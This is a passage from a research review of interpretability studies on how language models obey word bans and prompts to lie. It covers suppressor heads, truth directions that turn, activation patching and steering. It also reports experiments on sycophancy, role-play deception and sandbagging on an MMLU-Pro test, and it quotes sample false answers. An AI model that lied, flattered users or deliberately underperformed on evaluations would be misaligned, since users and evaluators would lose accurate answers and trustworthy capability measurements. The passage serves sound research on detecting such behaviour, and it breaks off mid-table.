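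L31H27, in the last layer, is also a suppressor, but it puts only 0.04% of its attention on the forbidden word, so it can't be getting its information from that position. Earlier heads have probably copied something about the ban to other positions, where L31H27 reads it, but first-order patching does not trace such routes. A list of 35 components is therefore not yet an explanation, because two heads can have the same effect on the answer but produce it in quite different ways. The seven MLP layers are even less well understood, since Wang and colleagues set them aside for lack of earlier work on how to analyze such layers.

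The heads that attend to the forbidden word attend to it more when it is the correct answer. This is efficient, because lowering the score of "Florida" only matters when the model would otherwise output it. But it's hard to see how the heads detect that the word is the correct answer.

How much attention a word gets depends on how well a query vector, computed at the last position, matches a key vector, computed at the word. Wang and colleagues exchanged the queries between competing and non-competing runs, and the attention did not change. This suggests that the attention to "California" in the ban does not arise because the model has already recalled "California" at the last position, producing a query that matches that word. Altering the information about the word's place in the prompt did not change the attention either.

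The key can't reflect the question, because the ban comes before the question and Llama-2 processes each word using only the words before it. The key for "California" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about a bridge or a river. That leaves the banned word itself to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also observed that some heads attend more to certain words, or to categories such as countries. If such words were more common among the correct answers than among the control bans, the heads would seem to single out correct answers even without information about which answers are correct. Wang and colleagues did not settle the matter, and concluded only that the model must use some more complicated mechanism. Quirks of this kind in the heads also leave the smaller models open to trick prompts, in which a passing mention of a word is enough to suppress it.

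### Where the wrong answer comes from

In this account, the model needs no mechanism for selecting a wrong answer. When the forbidden word's score falls, the softmax function divides the lost probability among all the other words in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose a model gives its first answer 90%, its second 4% and its third 2%. If a ban lowers the first to 0.8% and leaves the other scores alone, the second rises to about 40% and the third to about 20%. The second answer is now the most likely because it already ranked above the remaining words.

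Wang and colleagues' examples follow this pattern. When a prompt forbids the correct answer "Football", the next distinct candidate, "Tennis", takes its place. "Distinct" here means a different reply, because a model's list of likely tokens often includes other spellings or beginnings of the same answer.

This explains why the wrong answers are usually sensible. The runner-up for a question about a sport is another sport, because the model's knowledge of the subject and of the kind of answer required still shapes the rest of the list. The substitute may also be true. If a country has two acceptable names, banning one could bring up the other. In Wang and colleagues' own copy of the 7B model, the runner-up on the bridge question was "San Francisco", which is the right place but not a state.

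If this account is right, the wrong answer a model gives under a ban should usually be its second most likely answer without the ban. Anyone can check this without looking inside the model. If models instead picked clearly absurd answers or avoided near misses, something would have to be selecting answers because they are false.

This test doesn't work on true/false questions, because there is only one other answer. "False" wins whether the model lowers the score of "True" or reverses the verdict in a separate step. The account is also weaker for these questions because the prompt names no forbidden word for a head like L18H9 to attend to.

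### Components that raise the forbidden word

Some components raise the forbidden word's score. The count of 35 suggests this, because if the top 35 components already produce the full effect, the other 1,022 must have almost no net effect. Since the list is in order of strength, the components just below the cut-off probably still suppress the word a little, so others must cancel them out.

A component shows up as a promoter only if it raises the correct answer more when the prompt forbids that answer. The patching score measures only the difference between the two runs, and the model recalls the fact in both, so a component that raised "California" equally under both bans would score zero. The promoters therefore need not be the parts that recall the fact.

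Copying could produce this result. The competing prompt contains the word "California" and the paired prompt does not, so any attention head that promotes words from the prompt will favour the correct answer only in the competing run. The ban would then both suppress and promote the answer, because it has to mention the word to forbid it.

Evidence from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, also fits this explanation. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues took the average difference in the residual stream between requests with and without an instruction not to use a certain word. They then used the unembedding matrix to convert that difference into a score for each token. The banned word often ranked near the top. For a ban on "fish", the highest-scoring tokens included "fish", "Fish" and "marine". Adding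 this difference vector to the model's activations made the banned word more likely, so to steer the model away from a word, they had to subtract the vector for an instruction to *include* it.

The pattern had exceptions, such as the vector for "adult", which raised "youth" and "Children" instead. The requests also had no particular connection to the banned word, so the model was unlikely to say it and had little to suppress. The suppressor heads might have shown up more strongly on a competing prompt. Still, the result makes it plausible that a ban leaves a trace of the word itself in the model's activity, which any suppression has to counteract.

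The promoters may also serve as calibration, keeping the suppressors from going too far. A model trained to predict text is penalized heavily when a word it gave almost no chance appears, so limiting strong suppression could improve its predictions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a pair of opposed heads in a tiny model trained to sort lists. Both attend to the same tokens, but one copies them while the other slightly lowers them. The two heads run in parallel, so the second cannot be correcting an error it has detected in the first head's output. It seems to moderate the copying head's effect. In Llama-2, the promoters would instead moderate the suppressors, but the only evidence for that is this analogy.

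Researchers could separate the two explanations by mentioning the word without banning it, for instance in an unrelated sentence earlier in the prompt. Copying heads should raise the word just as much as when it is banned, but promoters that exist to offset suppression should do much less, because there would be none to offset.

### Banned words in newer models

Several later studies test parts of this account, though none repeats the component count on a newer model. Their results mostly agree that a ban adds a push against the word without erasing it from the model's activity, but they agree less on which parts of the model supply the push.

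Rana's study of Qwen2.5-7B is the closest in design, and 500 of its 2,500 prompts ask for facts. (The rest use idioms, common sense and invented scenes, and most of the results pool all five kinds.) Rana first measured how likely the expected word was without a ban, then added the ban and drew 16 answers per prompt. Where the word's starting probability was below 20%, it appeared in 5% of answers despite the ban. Where it was 80% or more, it appeared in 44%. A fitted curve summarises the trend:

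log-odds of breaking the ban = −2.95 + 2.76 × starting probability

This gives about 5% for a word that was initially very unlikely, 17% for one that started at 50%, and 45% for one that was nearly certain. Competing pushes would produce this trend, because a ban must push a likelier word further down.

But the trend explains little of the variation between single prompts, and the ban's strength varies too. Among words that started at a probability of 80% or more, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it didn't. Some of that gap is due to the definition of failure, since a failure leaves the word likely. But the two groups started out almost equally likely to give the word, so a ban of constant strength acting on words with different starting probabilities can't fully explain the results.

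In 27% of failures, the ban made the word more likely. It also did so in 13% of successes, but not enough to make the word the top answer. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough. The voting account easily explains both kinds of failure, because copying can outweigh suppression, as in the first, or suppression can be too weak, as in the second. In the remaining third of failures, the probability changed little, as though the suppressors had barely responded.

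Rana also used patching to find where the suppression happens. On a subset of 250 prompts, Rana replaced the activity at the last position with activity from a run without the ban, one layer at a time. Replacing it after the final layer restores the answer from the run without the ban, so the resulting rise in the word's probability, which averaged 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed, measures the whole suppression. The same replacement two layers earlier raised the probability by no more than 0.07. The last two layers could still get information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt and suppress the word again, so they can supply at least four fifths of the suppression by themselves.

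Replacing only the attention output of a single layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10. That fits the idea that several parts share the work, although it does not show how many. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, the patching reused activity that earlier patches had already altered.)

Attention to the banned word was about the same whether the model obeyed or failed. For the most likely words, heads gave it on average 1.2% of their attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. An average over every head could miss a suppressor head, however. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads, so if one went from ignoring the word to giving it 57% of its attention, as L18H9 does in Llama-2, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To rule out such heads, Rana would have to patch them one by one, which the paper leaves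 to future work.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, examined individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B. Their prompts introduce a topic, include an instruction not to mention a certain word, and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They switched off each of the model's roughly 1,000 heads in turn and measured the effect on the forbidden word. By their count, 29.7% of the heads suppress it, 26.7% promote it and 43.7% do neither. Most of the effects are tiny, and 15 to 20 heads account for at least 80% of the promotion.

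This looks much like the pattern in Llama-2, where many heads push in opposing directions and a small group produces most of the effect. But the strongest heads in the newer model changed the word's score by up to 4 points in either direction, while the entire average suppression in the 7B Llama-2 is equivalent to about 7 points. The effect may be spread less evenly across heads in the newer model, although the two measurements are not strictly comparable.

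Mann and colleagues also found the strongest heads much earlier in the model than Rana's patching did, which pointed mainly to the final layers. Their strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 of 32, and their strongest promoters were in layers 12 to 17. The difference in method probably explains part of this gap. Switching off a head also removes whatever it would have passed on to later layers, so the measured effect of an early head includes suppression that a later head carries out. First-order patching attributes that suppression to the later head.

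Mann and colleagues interpret the promotion as "ironic rebound", a term from experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more, but their comparison does not establish this. They measured rebound as the word's probability soon after the ban, relative to its probability after the longest stretches of other text. A word is more likely to appear just after a text has mentioned it, whether or not the text bans it. None of their conditions mentions the word without banning it, so ordinary copying could account for much of the effect. Of the nine models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound.

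Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing comparison. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe scenes such as an arctic environment. The prompt either told the model to include a concept, such as a white bear, told it not to mention the concept, or left the concept out. The model never named the concept in its output when told not to, but named it in 10% of descriptions when the prompt left it out.

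Overall, the heads gave slightly less attention to the concept's words under a ban than under a request to include them. A few heads in the middle layers did the reverse. The most extreme, L14H4, gave those words 6.8 percentage points more of its attention under the ban. A small set of ban-sensitive heads is what one would expect from the Llama-2 results, but Ramnauth and Scassellati observed the attention without intervening on it, so L14H4 could be making the banned word less likely, making it more likely, or having no effect on it.

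They also trained probes to detect the banned concept. At the last position, a banned concept was easiest to detect in the first few layers and became harder to detect after that. When the instruction was to include the concept, it stayed detectable much further into the model. Banning the concept never made it easier to detect overall than requesting it, so their results don't support a white bear effect in the strong sense either.

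Suppressor heads can act without a ban. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on completing sentences in which one name occurs twice and the right continuation is a different name. In each fully trained model, it identified the head that did most to favour the correct name over the repeated one. From the last position, these heads gave 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention, respectively, to the second occurrence of the repeated name, and they helped lower its score. Heads of this kind in GPT-2, called copy-suppression heads, also lower the scores of words already in the text.

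L18H9 fits the same description, which suggests that the 28 heads in Llama-2 might have first developed to make repeated words less likely. Models learn to do this because it improves their predictions of ordinary text, and training on instructions could then have adapted the same heads to suppress forbidden words. This would explain why the heads vary, since none of them would have developed for this task. Confirming it would require showing that the same head suppresses both repeated and forbidden words in one model.

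All of these experiments concern the next word or a short passage without written reasoning. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested bans in the word game Taboo, in Italian. The model had to describe a word without using the forbidden words on its card or other words from the same roots. Google's Gemma-3-4B obeyed on 91.2% of 194 cards. GPT-OSS-20B obeyed on 97.4% when it could reason first and on 72.2% when it couldn't. Without a ban, the two models would have avoided the forbidden words on only a quarter to a third of the cards, so the bans had a large effect in every case. A ban is easier to obey here than in the forbidden-fact task because there are many ways to describe a word without using the forbidden ones.

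Candussio and colleagues also used software to imitate voting a word down. It set the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity at each step, so the model didn't have to enforce the ban itself. Gemma then complied on 98.5% of the cards. In a variant, the software intervened only when Gemma completed a forbidden word, going back to block that word's first token. When Gemma acted as the guesser, it put the target among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those written under an ordinary ban. Blocking a word at the last moment was enough to produce a usable substitute, and the model didn't need to plan around the missing word.

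With reasoning switched on, GPT-OSS-20B never used a forbidden word itself. In the five or so descriptions that still broke the rules, it used another word from the same root. A push against one particular word would allow these failures, but so would a written check that looks only for exact matches.

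## Second account: the model settles the truth and then reverses it

On the second account, a model told to judge a statement wrongly first estimates whether the statement is true and later reverses the result. Unlike a ban on a word, this instruction doesn't specify a word for the model to suppress.

Three studies of successively newer models bear out most of what this account predicts, though none shows that the reversal itself produces the wrong answer. (Researchers here call any prompt that asks for wrong answers a lying prompt, whatever the model may or may not intend.)

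### Getting a one-word lie

Campbell and colleagues first made this case in 2023, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. They took true and false statements on six topics from an existing dataset and kept those that the 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly with a probability above 85%. The larger model could very probably judge these statements correctly too, so its wrong verdicts were unlikely to result from an inability to tell true from false.

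The researchers' first attempts ran into a bias towards "False". They scored the model by whether "True" or "False" had the higher probability as its next word. When the model lied about a true statement, it tended to open with "False!", but when it lied about a false one, it first wrote a preamble such as "That's simple! Of course the statement is true". The model therefore seemed to answer "False" to nearly everything when judged on its first word. To fix this, the researchers wrote the opening of the reply themselves, for instance "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", and had the model supply the next word. With the best lying prompts, the model's accuracy then fell below 5% on both true and false statements.

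The prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, though first-word scoring can overstate such failures. *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes full replies from the 7-billion version, which often opened with "wink wink" and then gave the wrong verdict. The 70-billion version sometimes reversed its false answer. In one reply, it agreed that Death Valley is the highest point in the United States, added a sarcasm alert, and then called the statement false.

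One of Campbell and colleagues' prompts told the model to output "True" if the statement was false and "False" if it was true, but the model still judged 81% to 91% of the science statements correctly, depending on the opening the researchers supplied. Most prompts that asked for lies, deception or inaccuracy brought the figure below 10%. This counts against a general reversal step, because an explicit instruction to reverse the answer should trigger such a step more directly than any other prompt. In Llama-2, at least, the reversal seems tied to the idea of lying.

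### Probes that start reading backwards

Campbell and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the model's 5,120 attention heads at the last position of the prompt. They trained each probe to tell true statements from false ones under one kind of prompt, honest or lying, and then tested it under the other.

In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes carried over well, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%. Accuracy that far below chance means a probe's readings still depended on the truth but had the wrong sign. Honest and lying probes also had similar weights up to that depth and nearly opposite weights after it.

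Campbell and colleagues place the reversal at around layers 19 to 23. They also acknowledge that the signal that reverses could represent intent or the coming answer instead of truth. Jayabahu showed that a probe fitted only on honest prompts can't distinguish truth from the answer the task calls for.

### Copying honest activity into a lying run

To test whether these layers affect the verdict, Campbell and colleagues patched the outputs of attention heads from an honest run into a lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%, which isn't far above the 50% that would result if patching made the verdicts random.

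They then searched those five layers, which contain 320 heads, for the ones responsible. They patched all the heads but one, leaving out a different head each time, and measured accuracy on 50 science statements. Leaving out most heads made no difference, but leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy. When they patched only those 46, accuracy on the full set of science statements reached 83%, higher than with all 320. Some of the other heads may counteract the correction.

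The search used one topic and one pair of prompts. The table shows how the same 46 heads did on every topic, with accuracies in per cent:

| Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 | 48.2 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 9.3 |
| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 13.1 |
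| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 40.0 |

The patched model still gave more wrong answers than right ones on inventions and chemical elements. On elements, the honest run was only 64.8% accurate, so patching had less to restore, and it closed about 62% of the gap between the lying and honest runs. On inventions, patching closed only a third of the gap, compared with 86% on science facts.

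The supplied opening is a likelier cause of the low honest score on elements than ignorance is. To score 15.1% by reversing its verdicts, the model would have to know the truth of about 85% of the statements. With another lying prompt, Campbell and colleagues compared the original opening with one that starts "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions". The new opening raised patched accuracy from 49.6% to 89.0% on inventions and from 49.6% to 91.4% on elements. So the weak results depend heavily on how the reply begins, and the topics themselves may not be an obstacle.

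The effect of patching the 46 heads also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner", patching brought accuracy on science facts back to only 44%. When it asked for a "deceptive manner", copying the heads' activations from the honest run into the lying run restored accuracy to 88.7%, but copying them the other way lowered the honest run's accuracy only to 71.1%. For that prompt, the lies depend on these heads, but the heads alone are not enough to produce them.

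Campbell and colleagues also erased from the model's activity the information a linear classifier could use to tell true from false, changing the rest as little as possible. Erasing it in most groups of five layers changed the verdicts little under either prompt. Erasing it in layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, followed by layers 25 to 29. This test gives better evidence than a probe that the model uses the information, although they erased it only at the last 15 positions.

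The critical layers for a reversed verdict lie about a quarter of the way through the model. The attention layers that write the verdict come much later. Attention layers before layer 40 contribute almost nothing directly to the difference between the scores of "True" and "False", and layers 45 to 75 make most of the direct contribution. Rana's patching of bans in Qwen2.5-7B pointed to the last two of 28 layers. The models and methods differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an order to lie takes effect at an earlier stage than a ban on a word.

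### How the order to lie reaches the answer

The instruction to lie usually comes before the question, while the model forms its reply at the end of the prompt. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) traced how information passes from one to the other in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. They instructed the model to "tell a lie or deceive the user", then asked questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia. Such questions have many wrong answers, so the model had to produce one of them as well as avoid the correct one.

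A chat model's template adds a few formatting tokens after the user's last word, including a marker that closes the user's turn and a header that labels the next turn as the assistant's. These filler tokens carry no content of their own, but the model runs every layer at each of them, and they can hold information from earlier in the prompt.

Huan and colleagues decoded the residual stream at each layer and position as though it came from the final layer. At the question mark after "Australia", the late layers gave "Canberra" a high probability, even though the instruction to lie had already appeared. Two tokens later, within the template, their predictions shifted between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". None of these candidates appeared in the text, because at the filler tokens before the last one the final layer predicted the next piece of the template instead. At the last token, the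 model settled on "Melbourne".

This sequence illustrates the two-step account. It comes from one example, although Huan and colleagues report similar sequences for other questions. When they asked for the truth, the model also went through the right answer before beginning its reply, so passing through candidate answers isn't specific to lying.

An extra step should also delay the answer. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, found that models converge on their final output sooner when they tell the truth. They also found that the models' intermediate predictions have higher entropy when they lie, meaning that probability is spread more widely over the possible words. The entropy result is weaker evidence for an extra step, because a question with one right answer and many wrong ones lets a lying model spread probability over more options.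 In the Australia example, entropy was about 2 at "Canberra" and about 6 where the model chose among wrong cities.

To establish the route, Huan and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, or set the output of attention or MLP layers to zero, and had another language model grade the resulting lies. Averaged over 200 prompts, the results suggest this order of events:

1. At around layer 10, the filler tokens take in information about the subject, such as "Australia".
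2. At around layers 11 and 12, they take in the order to lie.
3. At around layer 13, the last position reads what they have gathered.

It is uncertain which of the first two steps comes first, because Huan and colleagues blocked attention in windows of five layers, which is wider than the gap between the steps. They also found that zeroing the MLPs at the filler tokens anywhere from layer 1 to layer 15 made the model lie less well and often tell the truth instead. The effect was strongest near layer 2. They report that neither the subject nor the order to lie has reached the filler tokens by then, so those early MLPs can't be combining the two. The MLPs may be preparing the filler tokens for what comes later.

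None of these interventions had much effect when the model was instructed to tell the truth. The model can evidently get a correct answer to the last position without relying on the filler tokens, but it needs them to lie. This fits the idea that the model lies by adding further computation to ordinary recall.

Campbell and colleagues' results by position agree, although the earlier model used a different template. Patching their 46 heads at the last position alone raised accuracy on science facts only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Patching them at the last five or last ten positions raised it to 35.2%, and at the last 15 to 70.4%. Judging by the length of the supplied reply, the five positions added in the last step probably cover the marker at the end of the user's turn and the first words of that reply. In both models, much of the relevant computation seems to happen just after the question ends.

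Huan and colleagues also looked for heads that the lie depends on. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head that reduced it most when removed along with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the rate of wrong answers under the lying prompt to the ordinary error rate.

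Longer replies changed too, at least in the example given. Asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the model described him as a line cook from New Orleans who was good at making jambalaya. With 20 attention heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, somewhat later in the network. In Llama, they could also adjust how often the model lied. They took the average difference in the model's activity between prompts telling it to lie and prompts telling it to be truthful, then shifted its activity along that difference in layers 10 to 15. Under a lying prompt, shifting towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and shifting the other way lowered it to zero. The shift towards honesty lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than two percentage points.

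These experiments show that a few heads are essential for the lie, but not what those heads do. If they only carry the instruction to lie from the start of the prompt to the filler tokens, zeroing them would stop the instruction from getting there, and the model would answer normally. This would happen whether the model usually lies by reversing a judgment about what is true or by suppressing the correct word. Patching in heads from an honest run would have the same effect, because those heads would carry the honest prompt's instruction.

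### A truth direction that turns

Testing whether the model reverses itself requires tracking how its representation of truth changes across layers. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations in Motion* for Llama-3.1-8B, and in less detail for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. They built on *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which found that the internal representation of a statement can switch from non-factual to factual within a few turns of conversation. Yang and colleagues asked whether something similar happens from layer to layer within a single prediction.

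At each layer, they averaged the model's activity over the true statements, averaged it over the false ones, and subtracted:

truth direction = average for true statements − average for false statements

They did this separately for the honest and the lying prompt, which gives two directions, a and b, per layer. The cosine similarity measures the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

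The cosine similarity is 1 when the two directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If they are at right angles, the pattern that distinguishes true from false under an honest prompt does not do so under a lying prompt, though another pattern may.

In the earliest layers, activity from the honest and lying prompts largely overlapped. True and false statements then separated into clusters, and the truth directions for the two prompts were nearly parallel. From about layer 9, the lying direction rotated away from the honest one, passing through a right angle and ending up nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues measured this in the full residual stream and used two-dimensional projections only for figures.

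They repeated the test with 156 lying prompts, ranging from "Lie on the following question" to "Give answers that oppose what is true". For each prompt, they measured the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. A change from parallel to opposite is a drop of 2. The average drop was 1.45, over prompts and trials where the model lied. Results were noisier in Olmo, which followed the lying prompts less reliably.

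The LessWrong post had earlier reported the same pattern in 15 models from four families. In one of the smallest, Qwen-1.8B, the directions stayed almost parallel all the way through the last layer, and the model never lied. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* extended the work to 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that how far the directions turned reliably predicted whether a model could lie. Long and colleagues, whose probes predict the model's output instead of the truth, also found that deceptive prompts shifted the activity most in the early-to-middle layers.

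*Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, activity under honest prompts separated from activity under lying prompts at layers 8 and 9, while true statements separated from false ones only at layers 13 and 14. The lying direction began to turn at about the same depth as this second separation. So the model represented the instruction to lie before it had clearly sorted the statement as true or false. It could still reverse the truth later, as this account claims, but it already has information about the instruction when it settles what is true.

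There is also a way to get the turn without reversing anything. Suppose the residual stream keeps a truth signal of strength t, and later layers add a separate signal of strength a for the word the model is about to produce. Under an honest prompt the signals agree, so the difference between true and false statements is (t, a). Under a lying prompt the answer signal changes sign, which gives (t, −a). If the two signals are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity is

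(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This cosine is 1 before the answer signal appears, 0 when the two signals are equally strong, and −0.8 when the answer signal is three times as strong as the truth signal. The directions go from parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, as in the experiments, even though the truth signal never changes. This could realistically happen because signals persist in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels them.

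The late layers are weaker evidence for this account than they look. A model that says "False" about true statements must at some point carry the opposite answer signal from a model that answers truthfully. The agreement in the early layers is stronger evidence, because the model's output doesn't guarantee it.

### The same turn in other tasks

Yang and colleagues compared lying with three other tasks. In the first, the system prompt told the model to be sycophantic by always agreeing with the user, and the user then stated a wrong opinion about a statement. In a spatial task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. For this task, the researchers compared left–right directions instead of truth directions.

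The last comparison was meant to show no reversal. It used ordinary wrong answers, often called hallucinations, from a model prompted to be helpful and honest. The researchers asked each question ten times and compared questions the model answered correctly at least eight times with those it got wrong at least eight times.

They also checked each result against chance by shuffling the true/false or left/right labels 10,000 times and recomputing the turn:

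| Task | Prompts | Average turn (0 to 2) | Shuffles with at least as large a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | Under 0.01% |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 63.2% |
| Spatial | 20 | 1.40 | Under 0.01% |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.03% |

The spatial result is the most revealing because describing a table from Bob's seat involves no lying, yet the left–right direction turned almost as far as the truth direction did. Yang and colleagues conclude that turning is a general way for a model to transform what it has represented, and that deception is only one use of it. But the separate-signal explanation fits this task equally well, because the correct answer for Bob is always the opposite of Alice's.

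For sycophancy, they describe the same two-stage pattern as for lying, but their test doesn't support this. Random labels produced a reversal at least as large more than half the time. The measure takes the largest drop among all pairs of early and late layers, so it will find a sizeable drop even in noise. Another weakness is that the user's opinion in the task is always wrong, so "True" in that opinion marks a false statement and "False" marks a true one. The model can comply by copying the user's word, without first working out whether the statement is true and then reversing the answer.

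Hallucination passes the statistical test even though it was supposed to be the case without a reversal. Its average is the lowest of the four, and Yang and colleagues rely more on the shape of the activity. True and false statements were harder to separate when the model got them wrong, and in later layers they lay along curves that a single direction describes badly. This distinguishes lying from error, but the control is looser than it could be. The lying test compares the same statements under two prompts, while the hallucination test compares different questions under one prompt. Also, a model that knew nothing would get a true/false question wrong about five times in ten, so one that is wrong eight times in ten probably has a firm misconception or a preference for one reply.

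### What happens when the lie fails

Sometimes the model gave the true answer even when prompted to lie. If the model lies by estimating the truth and then reversing it, a failed lie should contain the estimate without the reversal, and should look like an honest answer in the later layers.

To check single statements, Yang and colleagues measured the activity at each layer along three directions. The first separates true statements from false ones, the second separates honest runs from successful lies, and the third separates successful lies from failed ones. This let them plot each run as a path through the layers. The paths for an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed lie started close together and separated at about layer 9, where the truth directions also began to turn.

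Failed lies grouped with successful lies along the direction that separates honest runs from lies. The instruction to lie had therefore affected the model's activity even when it didn't change the answer, so these failures can't be cases where the model missed the instruction. Failed lies grouped with honest answers along the direction that separates success from failure.

Along the truth direction, however, failed lies matched neither group. An all-or-nothing reversal doesn't predict this. It looks more like a reversal that began but fell short, which would make the second account resemble the first, where the outcome depends on the sum of opposing contributions. The average turn for failed lies was also intermediate, at 1.03, but it comes from only six prompts, and the hallucination control scored 0.88 without any instruction to lie.

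A simple classifier could use these paths to sort runs into honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. It was right 90% of the time on new statements, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of this task is easy because the final layers contain the answer and the prompts differ in wording. When Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the system prompts and tested on those, accuracy fell to 77%. The classifier had therefore learned something about lying prompts in general, as well as some features of particular wordings.

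They also tried prompts that give the model a reason to lie without ordering it to. In one, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman whose job is to make the company sound as appealing as possible, and a customer asks whether a rigged emissions test was an accident. The model said that it was. The truth direction turned in these cases too. A classifier trained on ordered lies sorted the role-plays with 68% accuracy, compared with 82% for one trained on role-plays. The role-play classifier sorted the ordered lies with 76% accuracy, compared with 90% for one trained on ordered lies. The two kinds of lie seem to involve much, but not all, of the same processing in the model.

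### Whether the turn causes the lie

Yang and colleagues patched attention heads to connect the turn in the truth direction with the model's behaviour. They ran the model on an honest prompt and replaced the output of chosen heads with those heads' average output under a lying prompt. Most of the earlier work patched in the opposite direction. They measured how much the replacement changed the scores of "True" and "False", and how far it turned the truth direction.

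When Yang and colleagues patched heads one at a time, most had almost no effect. The few that mattered were mainly in layers 13 to 15. When they patched the strongest heads together, adding them one by one up to 30, the shift in the answer and the turn in the truth direction grew together. Patching equal numbers of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. Huan and colleagues used a different intervention on the same model, zeroing heads while it answered open questions, and also found particularly influential heads in layers 13 and 15.

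Yang and colleagues write that the patching shows only that the turn in the truth direction and the wrong answer appear to have a common cause, not that the turn causes the wrong answer. Heads that carry the instruction to lie could be that cause. They might change the answer and turn the truth direction separately, or the turn might be a by-product of the changed answer. The timing also remains partly unexplained, because the turn starts at about layer 9, several layers before the heads with the strongest effect.

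A direct test would take a run in which the model lies, restore only the component that separates true from false to its honest orientation, leave everything that marks the prompt as a lying prompt in place, and see whether the verdict changes. The steering experiments come close but do not isolate that component. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports that steering reduced lying only in the layers where the truth direction turns, but its method, like Huan and colleagues', pushes activity along the difference between lying and honest prompts. It could therefore work by weakening the instruction to lie, before the model has reversed anything.

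## Third account: models fail to comply through habit or missing skill

Even when Llama-3.1-8B failed to lie as instructed, the instruction had a detectable effect on the model. A correct answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed the instruction, and something else must cause it to answer correctly.

Training may have made the model favor statements because they are true, strongly enough to outweigh some instructions to make false ones. If multiple-choice questions in training were nearly always followed by the right letter, the model may also produce that letter out of habit, whatever else the prompt contains. Or the model may lack the skill to find the right answer and change it to a different one within a single prediction.

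These explanations predict different things. If models favor truth itself, they should fail to follow instructions to deceive more often than equally complicated instructions that involve no falsehood. If they fail out of habit, they should fail less often when the question doesn't resemble the ones in training. If they lack a skill, they should fail even when the instruction is clear and harmless.

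### An order to underperform

Cacioli tested whether an examiner could detect sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, from a model's answers alone. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of prompt, for a total of 24,000 answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test with ten options per question, and the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

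The first prompt asked for ordinary answers. The second told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. The third had three versions, each covering about a third of the questions: answer as a struggling undergraduate, answer as a contrarian who disagrees with the consensus, or pick the option least likely to be correct. The fourth warned of a high-stakes test under close scrutiny but didn't ask for bad answers. It changed no score by more than about two percentage points, so a tense tone alone has little effect.

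Before collecting any data, Cacioli registered a prediction. Under the order to underperform, at least three of the twelve combinations of model and subject would score significantly below the 10% that guessing gives. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Subject | Normal | Underperform | Struggling student | Contrarian | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
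| Qwen2.5-7B | Physics | 33.8 | 26.8 | 32.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |
| | Law | 30.0 | 30.6 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 12.0 |
| | Psychology | 63.2 | 61.6 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 5.4 |
| | Economics | 54.6 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Physics | 27.4 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| | Law | 26.4 | 15.6 | 25.1 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| | Psychology | 57.6 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 25.1 | 34.3 |
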